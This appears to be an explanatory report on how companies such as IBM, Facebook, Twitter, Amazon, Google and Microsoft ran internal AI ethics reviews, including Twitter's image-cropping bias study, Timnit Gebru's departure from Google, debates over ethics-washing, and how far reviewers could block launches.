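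Nine members, most of the board, then resigned. Smith paused the project on 5 June, as news of the resignations came out. The board's vote had not stopped Axon from announcing the drone, but the resignations, along with public criticism that was already widespread, helped to halt the project within days.

Their departure mattered because they had studied the proposal and could say publicly what was wrong with it. People learned much less from Acquisti's withdrawal from ATEAC, since the council had not yet seen anything to object to. Floridi argued at the time that resigning might become "the only solution in the future", but that he should first try to make a difference from inside. Axon's members resigned only after four years of giving advice. After leaving, they could no longer see what Axon developed next, though Smith had paused the drone without promising to abandon it.

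## How did review work at IBM, Facebook, Twitter and Amazon?

IBM had an internal board that could turn down a client, much as Google Cloud's committee for custom deals could. Facebook and Twitter relied on specialist teams that tested AI systems and advised the engineers who built them. There is no good evidence that either company let those teams stop a launch. Amazon is the hardest to judge. Executives appear to have made the decision behind its best-known restriction on AI, a pause on police use of face recognition.

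| Company | Who decided | What started a review | What the company published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | The AI Ethics Board, under a committee of senior executives | A representative in a business unit referred a project | Its procedure and a few examples |
| Facebook | Product teams and senior managers | Usually a product team asking for help | Its methods, some tools and a dataset |
| Twitter | Product managers and senior executives | A questionnaire for engineers, or public complaints | A full study of image cropping, with code |
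| Amazon | Probably executives, for the police pause | Unclear | An announcement of the pause |

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics, co-chaired the board. Rossi had worked on IBM's ethical framework since about 2015, according to *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021). IBM dates the board to 2019, while Reuters gives 2018. Montgomery and Rossi became co-chairs in 2019, according to *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021), a summary of a World Economic Forum case study, so both dates could be right. Ganapini disclosed that she was then collaborating with a research team that Rossi led.

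IBM originally wanted its AI ethics board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI. By the board's fifth anniversary, IBM (2024) was describing its mission as "governance and decision-making". The board seems to have gained authority, although it was already turning down work in 2020.

Projects reached the board through "focal points", employees in each business unit who made the first assessment. They looked at what data a system used, who would use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. A focal point could deal with a project's risks directly or forward the project to the board, whose work was overseen by a committee of IBM's most senior leaders. The arrangement resembles Microsoft's, with focal points in place of Champs. But IBM's description contains no equivalent of Microsoft's three triggers, so a lot probably depended on what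 each focal point found worrying. The description dates from 2024, and the procedure may have been looser in 2020.

In its best-known case, early in the pandemic, IBM's board refused a client's request to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that manual checks were better for privacy because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. The board's objection differed from the one Microsoft's panel raised about traffic stops. IBM's board thought the client did not need the technology at all, so better accuracy would not have changed its decision.

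IBM left the face recognition business soon afterwards. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the exit in a letter to members of Congress on 8 June 2020, probably about three months after the refusal. Euronews gives the gap as six months, but that can't be right if the request came during the pandemic. Krishna wrote the letter during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and in it he opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. It is unclear how much the board influenced the decision. Ganapini cites IBM's rethinking of face recognition as a sign that the company took ethics seriously, but either the board or the chief executive could have led that rethinking.

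By 2021 the board was also discussing implants and wearable devices that connect computers to brains. Montgomery said that these could help impaired people control their movements, but that hackers might use them to manipulate thoughts.

IBM was fairly open about cases with its employees but told outsiders much less. According to IBM (2023), the board made the results of its reviews available to all employees, which could help a focal point see how the board had treated a similar project. IBM's five-year review reported that more than 600 technology suppliers had taken its ethics training by the end of 2023, but did not include the number of projects the board had reviewed or refused.

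### Facebook's Responsible AI team

Facebook's team began in April 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from the site. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped build many of the company's algorithms, to examine how they affected society.

The fullest account of the team is Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021). Hao interviewed Quiñonero many times, as well as executives and current and former employees, many of them anonymous. Facebook disputes several of her conclusions.

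Facebook's team started with five people. Its members planned to write guidelines first, but hoped the team would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and stop those that broke the rules. That would have made its role much like that of Google's central reviewers. Former employees said it was hard to get money for work that did not help the company grow.

Mark Zuckerberg first met Quiñonero about the team on 20 September 2018, three weeks after President Trump promoted the claim that social media companies were biased against conservatives. After the meeting, the team received more money and staff, and its top priority was AI bias, in which a system treats some groups of users worse than others. Hao argues that Facebook's leaders favoured this subject because it could help them avoid regulation without slowing growth. A spokesperson denied this and said Facebook had built the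 team "because it was the right thing to do".

Bias was a problem at Facebook, which was running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them for it. A few months later, the US housing department accused Facebook of using traits such as race to decide who saw housing advertisements.

But the team had no mandate to limit misinformation by changing the systems that recommended posts and groups. Hao went through Facebook's list of related projects and found that no other team had that mandate either. Facebook replied that it divided the work among teams with the relevant expertise, and Quiñonero said his team could not feasibly study everything.

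In a 2016 presentation, a Facebook researcher reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendation tools. A task force that Facebook formed in 2017 found that reducing political polarisation would also reduce engagement (likes, comments, shares and other activity). Most of its proposals did not go ahead.

Before fully launching a new model, Facebook tested how it affected engagement. Engineers tried the model on a small group of users and discarded it if engagement fell too much, according to Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018. A model that spread more outrage could therefore pass easily, and one that showed people calmer posts might fail.

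Fairness tests at Facebook were mostly optional. The company's Responsible AI team developed Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy for different groups, such as speakers with different accents. Hao found that no product team had to use it, and that Facebook still tied pay incentives to growth and engagement.

Facebook's own account, published three months later, is largely consistent with this. Facebook (2021) reported that product teams in its AI organisation were beginning to adopt fairness goals, and that it aimed "to eventually require" similar goals elsewhere. It had only begun to develop an impact assessment for AI. Its existing privacy review listed fairness among its eight expectations, so that review may have checked some AI products for fairness.

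### Two meanings of fairness

Facebook's policy department, which handled relations with governments, sometimes stopped AI models. Hao reports that the department used a definition of fairness that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidance.

Suppose conservative users post 60 false medical claims and liberal users post 30. A detector that catches 90% of each flags 54 conservative posts and 27 liberal ones. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance this is fair, because a group that posts more misinformation should have more of its posts flagged. The policy staff reportedly held that such a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. To satisfy them, the detector would have to let through 27 of the conservative posts it had caught.

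A former researcher told Hao that the policy staff blocked a medical misinformation detector because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The staff wanted the researchers to remove the difference first, but the former researcher said the model would then have had no effect on misinformation.

This account of the detector comes from one anonymous person. A spokesperson for the policy department denied a pattern of such behaviour, but declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Many of the incidents also happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. If the account is accurate, some people at Facebook could block AI models, and did so in a way that the company's responsible-AI specialists advised against.

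### The Responsible Innovation team

Facebook had a separate team for the broader question of whether a planned product might harm people, whether or not it used AI. Margaret Stewart, a design executive who helped found it, compared it to a family doctor who tries to prevent illness and refers patients to specialists. Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, describes how it worked:

1. A product team came for advice early in the design process, either during office hours or for a longer "foresight workshop".
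2. The two teams chose the most relevant of ten subjects, which included privacy, fairness, well-being and economic security.
3. They brought in Facebook's specialists and sometimes outsiders, such as a philosopher, a filmmaker or people whom the product might affect.
4. Together they listed possible harms and planned how to reduce them.

Early in the pandemic, the team wrote guidance asking designers of COVID-19 products to consider whether profiteers could exploit those products. Other teams reviewed products for privacy and safety before launch.

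Zvika Krieger, who led the team, wanted to join projects while he could still ask whether Facebook should build the product at all. *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* (Axios, 2021) quotes him as saying that a request for an ethics check a week before launch was "not a real engagement". Starting early avoids the problem, described by interviewees to Ahlawat and colleagues, that reviewers arrive when only small fixes are possible. But in the process Stewart describes, the product team initiated contact, so a team with a risky idea could avoid review by not asking for it.

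Few of the team's cases are public. PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team advised Facebook Dating against letting users filter potential partners by race.

Facebook, which had renamed itself Meta in 2021, closed the team in September 2022. The team had about two dozen members. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals (Fortune, 2022). Bove (2023) reports in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that most of the members moved to product teams, and that Meta also decentralised its Responsible AI unit that year. Microsoft made a similar argument when it broke up Ethics & Society. Specialists who work beside engineers may well hear about problems sooner, but Meta no longer had a central group whose main job was to ask whether a product should exist. Rappler reported that Stewart called the reorganisation "sad" when she announced her departure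 later that year.

### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Rumman Chowdhury, who had previously run responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, joined Twitter in early 2021 to lead its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. That April, Twitter said the team's findings might lead it to remove an algorithm or change how it wrote policies.

Chowdhury wrote a questionnaire that sorted Twitter's models into high, medium and low risk. The engineers responsible for a model answered the questions, and her team worked with them to test it for the problems their answers suggested. In June 2021 the team was still going through Twitter's inventory of models. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she wanted her team to be "trusted consultants" (*A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, 2021). She valued regular access to senior executives, but did not mention any power to overrule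 product teams.

#### The cropping complaint

Twitter's most detailed public review was of the software that cropped photographs for previews. From 2018 the software used a model trained on records of where people look in a picture. The model scored each part of a picture by how likely it was to attract attention, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the software seemed to choose white faces over Black ones.

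Twitter had tested its image-cropping model for racial and gender bias before release. It joined two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face the model selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter found no such bias, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), but it had not published the test and called that an oversight.

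Two hundred trials are too few to find a moderate bias reliably. A model with no preference would choose each group about 50% of the time, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce any result between 43% and 57%. A model that really chose white faces 54% of the time would give a statistically significant result in only about one test in five.

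#### The 2021 study

Two members of Chowdhury's team and another Twitter researcher repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also recorded each person's gender and ethnic group, and divided them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with between 213 and 1,348 photographs in each group. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they picked one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and noted which contained the point with the highest score. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about 1 percentage point.

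| Comparison | Favoured group | How often the model chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the first four results as differences from an even 50-50 split, so it reported the 54% as a 4% difference. The model chose Black people 46% of the time, so the gap between the two groups was 8 percentage points.

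The cause of the bias is less certain than its size. When the researchers scored each photograph separately, the model slightly favoured Black men over white men. They suggest that it reacted to contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the photographs. In one user's earlier informal test of 92 pairs on white backgrounds, the model favoured Black faces, which fits this explanation.

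Users had also complained that the software focused on women's bodies. The researchers examined 100 photographs of each gender and found that the software cropped at most three in each group away from the head, usually focusing on something like the number on a sports shirt. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the sample was small and contained only celebrity pictures.

Cropping to a single point can also magnify a small preference. If two faces have almost the same score, the software always crops to the higher-scoring one, so everyone who posts that picture gets the same crop. Yee and colleagues considered choosing at random among high-scoring points, but this would make crops unpredictable. They recommended removing the automatic crop where possible, arguing that even a model that treated every group equally would take the decision away from the person posting the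 picture.

#### What changed the product

The dates make public criticism a better explanation than the ethics team's findings for why Twitter stopped using the algorithm, although Gizmodo (2022) reported that it did so after the team found evidence of racial bias. Twitter promised on 1 October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping, before Chowdhury arrived. It began testing full-size previews in March 2021 and had released them to everyone by the time it published the study on 19 May. Photographs of a standard shape now appeared whole, while the software cropped others around the centre. Chowdhury said that her team's investigation followed the change. Early results could still have influenced the final design, since the researchers had collected their photographs in November 2020.

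The study's main contribution was therefore to measure the problem in a way others could check, since Twitter released the code and explained how to rebuild the dataset. Microsoft and Google published several accounts of products they had restricted, but none described a test of the company's own system in comparable detail.

#### The team's dismissal

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and the company dismissed almost the whole ethics team on 3 and 4 November. One member, Kristian Lum, wrote that Twitter had let go of everyone but one person.

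The team had expected this. Six former employees told Wired that members had hurried to publish their research before Musk took over, according to Business Insider. Chowdhury said that, until the sale went through, the company had shelved the team's work, including research on political bias that might have helped Twitter avoid unfairly penalising some viewpoints (The Quint, also citing Wired).

### Amazon and Rekognition

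On 10 June 2020, two days after IBM's letter to Congress, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, the face recognition service it sells through its cloud business. Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Other customers could keep using the service.

The announcement did not mention a review panel. It covered a whole class of customers and came in the same week as IBM's exit, during nationwide protests against police violence. This suggests that executives were responding to public and political pressure, though they may have taken internal advice first. Google's cloud reviewers, by contrast, had proposed limits on face recognition before the company sold it.

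It is unclear whether Amazon had a company-wide body for responsible-AI review by 2022, what would have triggered a review, or who could have blocked a launch. Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, had an ethical AI unit until Amazon laid it off in March 2023, according to a Financial Times report that Bove cites. There is no sign that this unit had any say over Rekognition.

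## How independent were the reviewers?

Almost all the reviewers worked for the company whose products they reviewed. Managers set their pay and promotions and could dismiss them or break up their teams, as Twitter did in November 2022. A reviewer who delayed a launch could therefore harm their own career, even if nobody told them to approve it.

The main reply to this objection is that outsiders know less about a system and review it later. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that outside auditors can usually see only a system's outputs, not its training data or earlier versions of the model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. They also tend to test a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people.

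An employee can get a design changed without publicity. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Google's Ethical AI research team noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, tended to assume that an engineer was a "he". A team member talked to an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. An outsider who spotted the same fault would probably have had to publicise it. But the fix depended on product engineers who were willing to listen, and in late 2020 the team criticised a technology that mattered far more to Google than Smart Reply.

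### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the *Gender Shades* study, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team had about a dozen members and mainly did research, so Google's treatment of the team is only indirect evidence of how it treated the people who reviewed launches. But it is the best-documented case of a large technology company overruling its in-house critics.

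Google already checked its employees' papers before publication, for example for trade secrets, and in 2020 it added a review for "sensitive topics". Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) found that the company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. A longer printing of the story, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), also lists bias in Google's own services. Staff whose job was to protect the company's reputation could therefore comment on research into its faults before it began.

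Dave and Dastin quote Google's internal explanation that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That concern is reasonable, but in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on recommendation systems, but added that they should not hide from the real challenges.

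Gebru's paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was about large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can then write convincing text of their own. She wrote it with Mitchell, other members of their team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They reported no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the four risks they described:

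- Training the models uses a lot of energy and money.
- The training text is too large for anyone to check, so the models absorb racist and sexist language from it.
- The models draw research effort away from other approaches that might achieve real understanding.
- The output is fluent enough to mislead people.

Google had a commercial interest in large language models because one of them, BERT, helped run its search engine. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody invited the Ethical AI team, which Simonite describes as more independent of the company's business priorities than the others.

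In October, Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, about the paper, and he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". In late November, her manager's manager, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed flaws, but told him he could only read it aloud to Gebru. According to Gebru's notes, the list included the criticism that the paper was too bleak and the claim that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

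On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. She said she would otherwise leave after making sure her team would cope. The other went to an internal list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. In it, she told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "there is zero accountability", and to think about pressure from outside the company. The next evening, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment, saying that parts of the second email were not what Google expected of a manager.

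### Two accounts of how she left

The table compares Dean's account, from an email to staff, with what Gebru and her colleagues said.

| Question | Google's account | Gebru's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did she leave? | She resigned when Google would not meet her conditions | Google fired her while she was waiting to discuss those conditions |
| Did reviewers have enough notice? | They had one day, and the rule was two weeks | She told the policy and public relations staff before writing the paper, then waited two months for comments |
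| Had Google approved the paper? | Someone approved it before the reviewers had replied | It had passed internal review |
| What was wrong with it? | It ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias | The objections were vague, and she was willing to revise it |

Gebru's claim that Google fired her is more convincing than Google's claim that she resigned. She had threatened to leave, but Google chose the date, and Kacholia wrote to her that the end of her employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". Vice argues that California law treats someone as fired if they give notice and the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru's manager, Bengio, reportedly knew nothing of a resignation.

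The accounts of the review can be reconciled, since Gebru could have told people about the paper months ahead and still sent the reviewers a draft the day before the deadline. But that doesn't explain why Google ordered her to withdraw the paper instead of correcting it. The draft had 128 references and mentioned work on cutting the models' costs and measuring their bias, although it argued that this work was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference that Gebru and her co-authors had sent the paper to later accepted it.

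Simonite could not establish who had decided against the paper, or why. One employee thought resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with responsible-AI teams that worked more closely with product groups. Gebru had also clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees. Google said the managers had held back their feedback partly because they feared she would spread it within the company. A commercial motive is therefore plausible but unproven. Whatever the motive, Google let unnamed people reject a critical paper and gave Gebru no way to answer them.

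Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021. According to Simonite's sources, she had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Google fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules, including by removing confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Google's stated grounds were unrelated to the paper, but within three months the company had removed both leaders of its most independent AI ethics group.

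The published version of the paper lists four authors, according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", evidently Mitchell. The "sensitive topics" review continued after the dispute, and employees told Bloomberg that it was still compulsory for some research in 2023.

Before Gebru, Meredith Whittaker had also said that her work on AI ethics put her job at Google at risk. Whittaker, who led a research group there, wrote that after the company closed ATEAC, it told her she would have to "abandon" that work to stay. This account comes from the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded. She had also helped to organise the 2018 staff walkout, which may have been the real reason for Google's demand.

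An employer can tolerate its researchers' criticism of its products. Gebru was working in Microsoft's research division when *Gender Shades* exposed faults in Microsoft's software. A product manager questioned her about it, but the laboratory put a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft deliberately kept its researchers fairly separate from the business, which probably helped. It may also have helped that the study criticised one product rather than a technology the company's main business relied on.

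### What people in these jobs told researchers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at industry events. Most interviewees described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but trouble arose when ethics advice threatened a launch date. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a product.

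Part of the problem was that product staff did not know the specialists existed. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. A director whose work relied heavily on automation said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms.

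Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their jobs, and 14 worked alone. Their organisations mostly acted only when bad publicity or regulators forced them to. Some interviewees used the fear of bad publicity, asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out.

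Interviewees in both studies had trouble proving the value of their work. A product manager can point to clicks or revenue, but nobody can count harms that never happened. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for firm evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He said he never saw any while he was there. The default was to keep the feature, so the person raising the concern had to prove the case for limiting it.

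Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each time a company rearranges its teams, people who depend on persuasion lose the contacts they need.

This work also carried personal risks. One man started the AI ethics work at a company but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if he became a whistleblower. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations within about a year. Many of those Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as an example of what could happen, especially to people from marginalised groups.

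In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd looked for the beliefs behind these difficulties, drawing on their own fieldwork and interviews with 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees. They describe three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers are the best judges of a problem, that technology can solve it, and that the market will reward the best solution. To be heard, an ethics specialist has to fit in with these beliefs, for instance by offering a software tool that promises a better product. This makes it hard to suggest that the company should not build the product at all. A senior research leader told the researchers that if a review step seemed to add no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

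Formal rules seem to help with this. Madaio, Stark and colleagues' *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes a fairness checklist designed with 48 AI practitioners, according to the abstract on the Inclusive Design Research Centre's website. The researchers concluded that a checklist could turn improvised habits into a procedure and strengthen the position of employees already raising concerns. An engineer can ignore a colleague's worry more easily than an unanswered question on a compulsory form. Aether's working group on bias and fairness contributed to the study, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist*. The checklist appears to be the one Microsoft used when writing its 2022 Standard.

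A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where a "sensitive use" went to a committee for approval. These interviewees mostly liked this system, which closely resembles Microsoft's, because it caught problems that less experienced colleagues would have missed. Several groups at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues went further and proposed giving people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, a veto that other considerations could not override.

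None of these studies can show how common the problems were. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, but people with the most serious stories may also have been the most afraid to. Several of the researchers worked in the industry, at Google, Microsoft, Spotify and the consultancy Accenture, which gave them better access and perhaps a reason to soften their criticism.

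Later evidence from Ahlawat and colleagues' 2023 interviews and Deng and colleagues' 2026 literature review supports the same conclusion. The review covers research published from 2019 onwards, so it is weaker evidence about the present than its date suggests.

### Was it ethics-washing?

The charge of ethics-washing, which the scholar Ben Wagner helped to make familiar, is that the committees exist for show and that companies use them to persuade governments that new laws are unnecessary. Companies could use a committee to persuade governments even if it did honest work.

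If the committees existed only for show, companies would publicise their principles widely, give reviewers little power and make no expensive changes as a result of reviews. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Google announced ATEAC before it had worked out how to defend its choice of members, and Facebook left its fairness tool optional.

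Costly refusals, such as Google Cloud's on credit scoring, do not fit the view that companies reviewed products only for good publicity. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. This silence makes refusals hard to count. It would also be odd if companies only wanted good publicity, since a refusal is the most persuasive thing they could advertise.

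Ali and colleagues consider ethics-washing too simple an explanation and prefer "decoupling", a term from the study of organisations. In decoupling, a company adopts a policy because outsiders expect one, but its daily work continues much as before, or staff follow the policy without anyone checking whether it achieves its purpose. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. Decoupling predicts uneven results, because the outcome depends on which employee raises a problem and which manager hears it. It fits the record better than a deliberate sham does, and it explains why Google's Ethical AI team could both fix Smart Reply and lose its leaders within a few years.

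The claim about regulation has some support too. At industry ethics events, Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away. But Microsoft and Amazon both said they wanted laws on face recognition. A company risks little by asking for laws until lawmakers propose a rule it dislikes, so the best test of the claim would be how the companies lobbied on particular bills.

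### A proposal for internal audits

Raji and colleagues wanted to make internal review less dependent on persuasion. They borrowed from aviation, medical devices and finance, where companies have long kept detailed records so that someone else can check their decisions. Under their proposal, a dedicated team of employees, separate from the product team, would audit a system against the company's own principles before launch. Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit's five stages with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

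| Stage | What the auditors do | What they find in the photo booth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Establish the purpose, the people affected and the relevant principles | The stakes are low, but the booth could exclude some customers |
| Mapping | Interview the engineers and list the ways the system could fail | It may not work for autistic people or for cultures where people smile differently in photographs |
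| Artifact collection | Gather the documents on the data and model, and demand any that are missing | About 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | It works less well for some groups, and face data raises privacy concerns |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | The company should retrain the model and let customers choose whether to use the feature |

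The paper also describes a hypothetical tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. In this example, the audit might lead the company to delay or end the project, but the company's leaders still make that decision and the audit only informs it.

If a model works less well for one group, somebody must decide how large a gap is acceptable. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that engineers asked him, "Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no clear answer. Microsoft's Standard left that decision to the product team.

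Companies adopted the audit proposal's documents more readily than its separate auditors. Google's cloud division adopted model cards, which Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues had introduced in 2019 and which the proposal includes. Microsoft's Impact Assessment overlaps substantially with the proposal's scoping stage, and in 2022 Google began rating risks by their size and likelihood, much as in the proposal's testing stage. These similarities don't prove that either company copied the proposal, since the proposal and both companies drew on older methods. Under Microsoft's Standard, product teams still ran their own tests. The closest example of the proposed audit was the Twitter ethics team's study of image cropping, but Twitter had already used the cropping system for years.

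Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". In finance, internal auditors can typically see any record and question anyone in the company, and outside checks back up their work. AI auditors before 2023 had little of this access or outside support. Raji and colleagues' proposal explains how to carry out an audit but not how to protect the auditors. Gebru and Mitchell were two of its nine authors. Ali and colleagues later called for whistleblower protection for people in these jobs, as had some groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop.

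## How far could reviewers block a launch?

Reviewers at Microsoft, Google and IBM stopped some projects, mostly requests from individual customers and products that had never been on sale. They were much less successful at stopping launches that top executives badly wanted. In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the chatbot Bard, but the company opened it to the public the same month.

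### Five tests of blocking power

A company can truthfully say that a committee has the power to stop a launch even if the committee sees few launches, or if an executive can reverse its decisions the next day. Five questions give a better idea of how much blocking power reviewers had:

1. Is review compulsory? If it isn't, a team that expects a refusal can avoid asking.
2. Does silence mean no? If reviewers haven't answered by the launch date, the product either waits or ships.
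3. Who decides? Specialists usually have less to gain from a launch than the executive whose division will sell the product.
4. Who can overrule the decision?
5. Does anyone record the outcome? Without a record, later reviewers can't cite a refusal as a precedent, and nobody can show that an executive ignored one.

The table applies these tests to the three companies' practices in about 2021 and 2022, except that IBM's procedure comes from a description it published in 2024.

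| Test | Microsoft, sensitive uses | Google, most products | Google Cloud | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is review compulsory? | Yes, but an employee has to recognise and report the case | No, though large language models needed a full review from 2021 | Yes | Only if a business unit's focal point refers the project |
| Does silence mean no? | Probably | No | Yes for custom deals, which needed unanimous approval | Unclear |
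| Who decides? | The Office of Responsible AI (ORA) and its panel, or top executives in novel cases | The Responsible Innovation team, or the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) | Two committees, or the ATRC | The AI Ethics Board |
| Who can overrule? | The Senior Leadership Team | The ATRC and the chief executive | The ATRC and the chief executive | Probably the senior leaders who oversee the board |
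| Is the outcome recorded? | Internally | Internally | Internally | Internally, for all employees to see |

Google Cloud's committee for custom deals had the most power, since a single doubtful member could at least delay a deal. Microsoft's reviewers had similar authority over the cases they saw, but they depended on other employees to report those cases. Reviewers had the least power over most other Google products, because nobody had to submit them for review.

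Top executives at all three companies could overrule AI reviewers, just as they can overrule the company's lawyers. But a lawyer who objects to a launch can usually point to a statute and a likely penalty. Before 2023, an AI reviewer could often point only to the company's own principles, and the executives also decided what those principles meant.

Companies also have a reason to keep objections out of writing. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* notes that an ethics team's written description of a risk can cause legal trouble if it surfaces in a lawsuit.

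### The known cases, by outcome

The table lists the best-documented cases. "Overridden" means the company went ahead without following its reviewers' or ethics specialists' recommendations. Google and Microsoft each dispute part of those accounts.

| Outcome | Case | Kind of project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | Microsoft would not support face recognition for traffic stops | Customer request |
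| Refused | Microsoft turned down a California police department's face recognition cameras | Customer request |
| Refused | IBM declined to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and masks | Customer request |
| Refused | Google Cloud voted against a custom credit-scoring system | Customer request |
| Refused | Google Cloud avoided a system for estimating callers' stress | Customer request |
| Refused | Google Cloud decided against a general credit-scoring product | New product |
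| Refused | Google Cloud would not sell general-purpose face recognition | New product |
| Held | Google put new emotion-reading services on hold | New product |
| Held | Google kept its Meena chatbot from the public | New product |
| Held | Google kept its image generator Imagen from the public | New product |
| Released with conditions | Microsoft allowed a trial of face recognition inside prisons | Customer request |
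| Released with conditions | Microsoft sold voice copying only to approved customers | New product |
| Released with conditions | Google sold celebrity recognition only to vetted media companies | New product |
| Released with conditions | Google published a voice-copying paper without the models | Research |
| Withdrawn later | Microsoft retired software that guessed emotion, gender and age | Product on sale |
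| Withdrawn later | Twitter dropped its automatic photo crop, mainly after public complaints | Feature in use |
| Overridden | Google released Bard against two reviewers' advice | Flagship product |
| Overridden | Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator without two safeguards its ethicists had proposed | New product |

Five of the seven refusals each concerned a single customer's request, or four if Microsoft's two police cases were the same one. The other two refusals and all three holds concerned products that Google had not yet released. None of these ten decisions required a company to take anything off the market or give up existing revenue.

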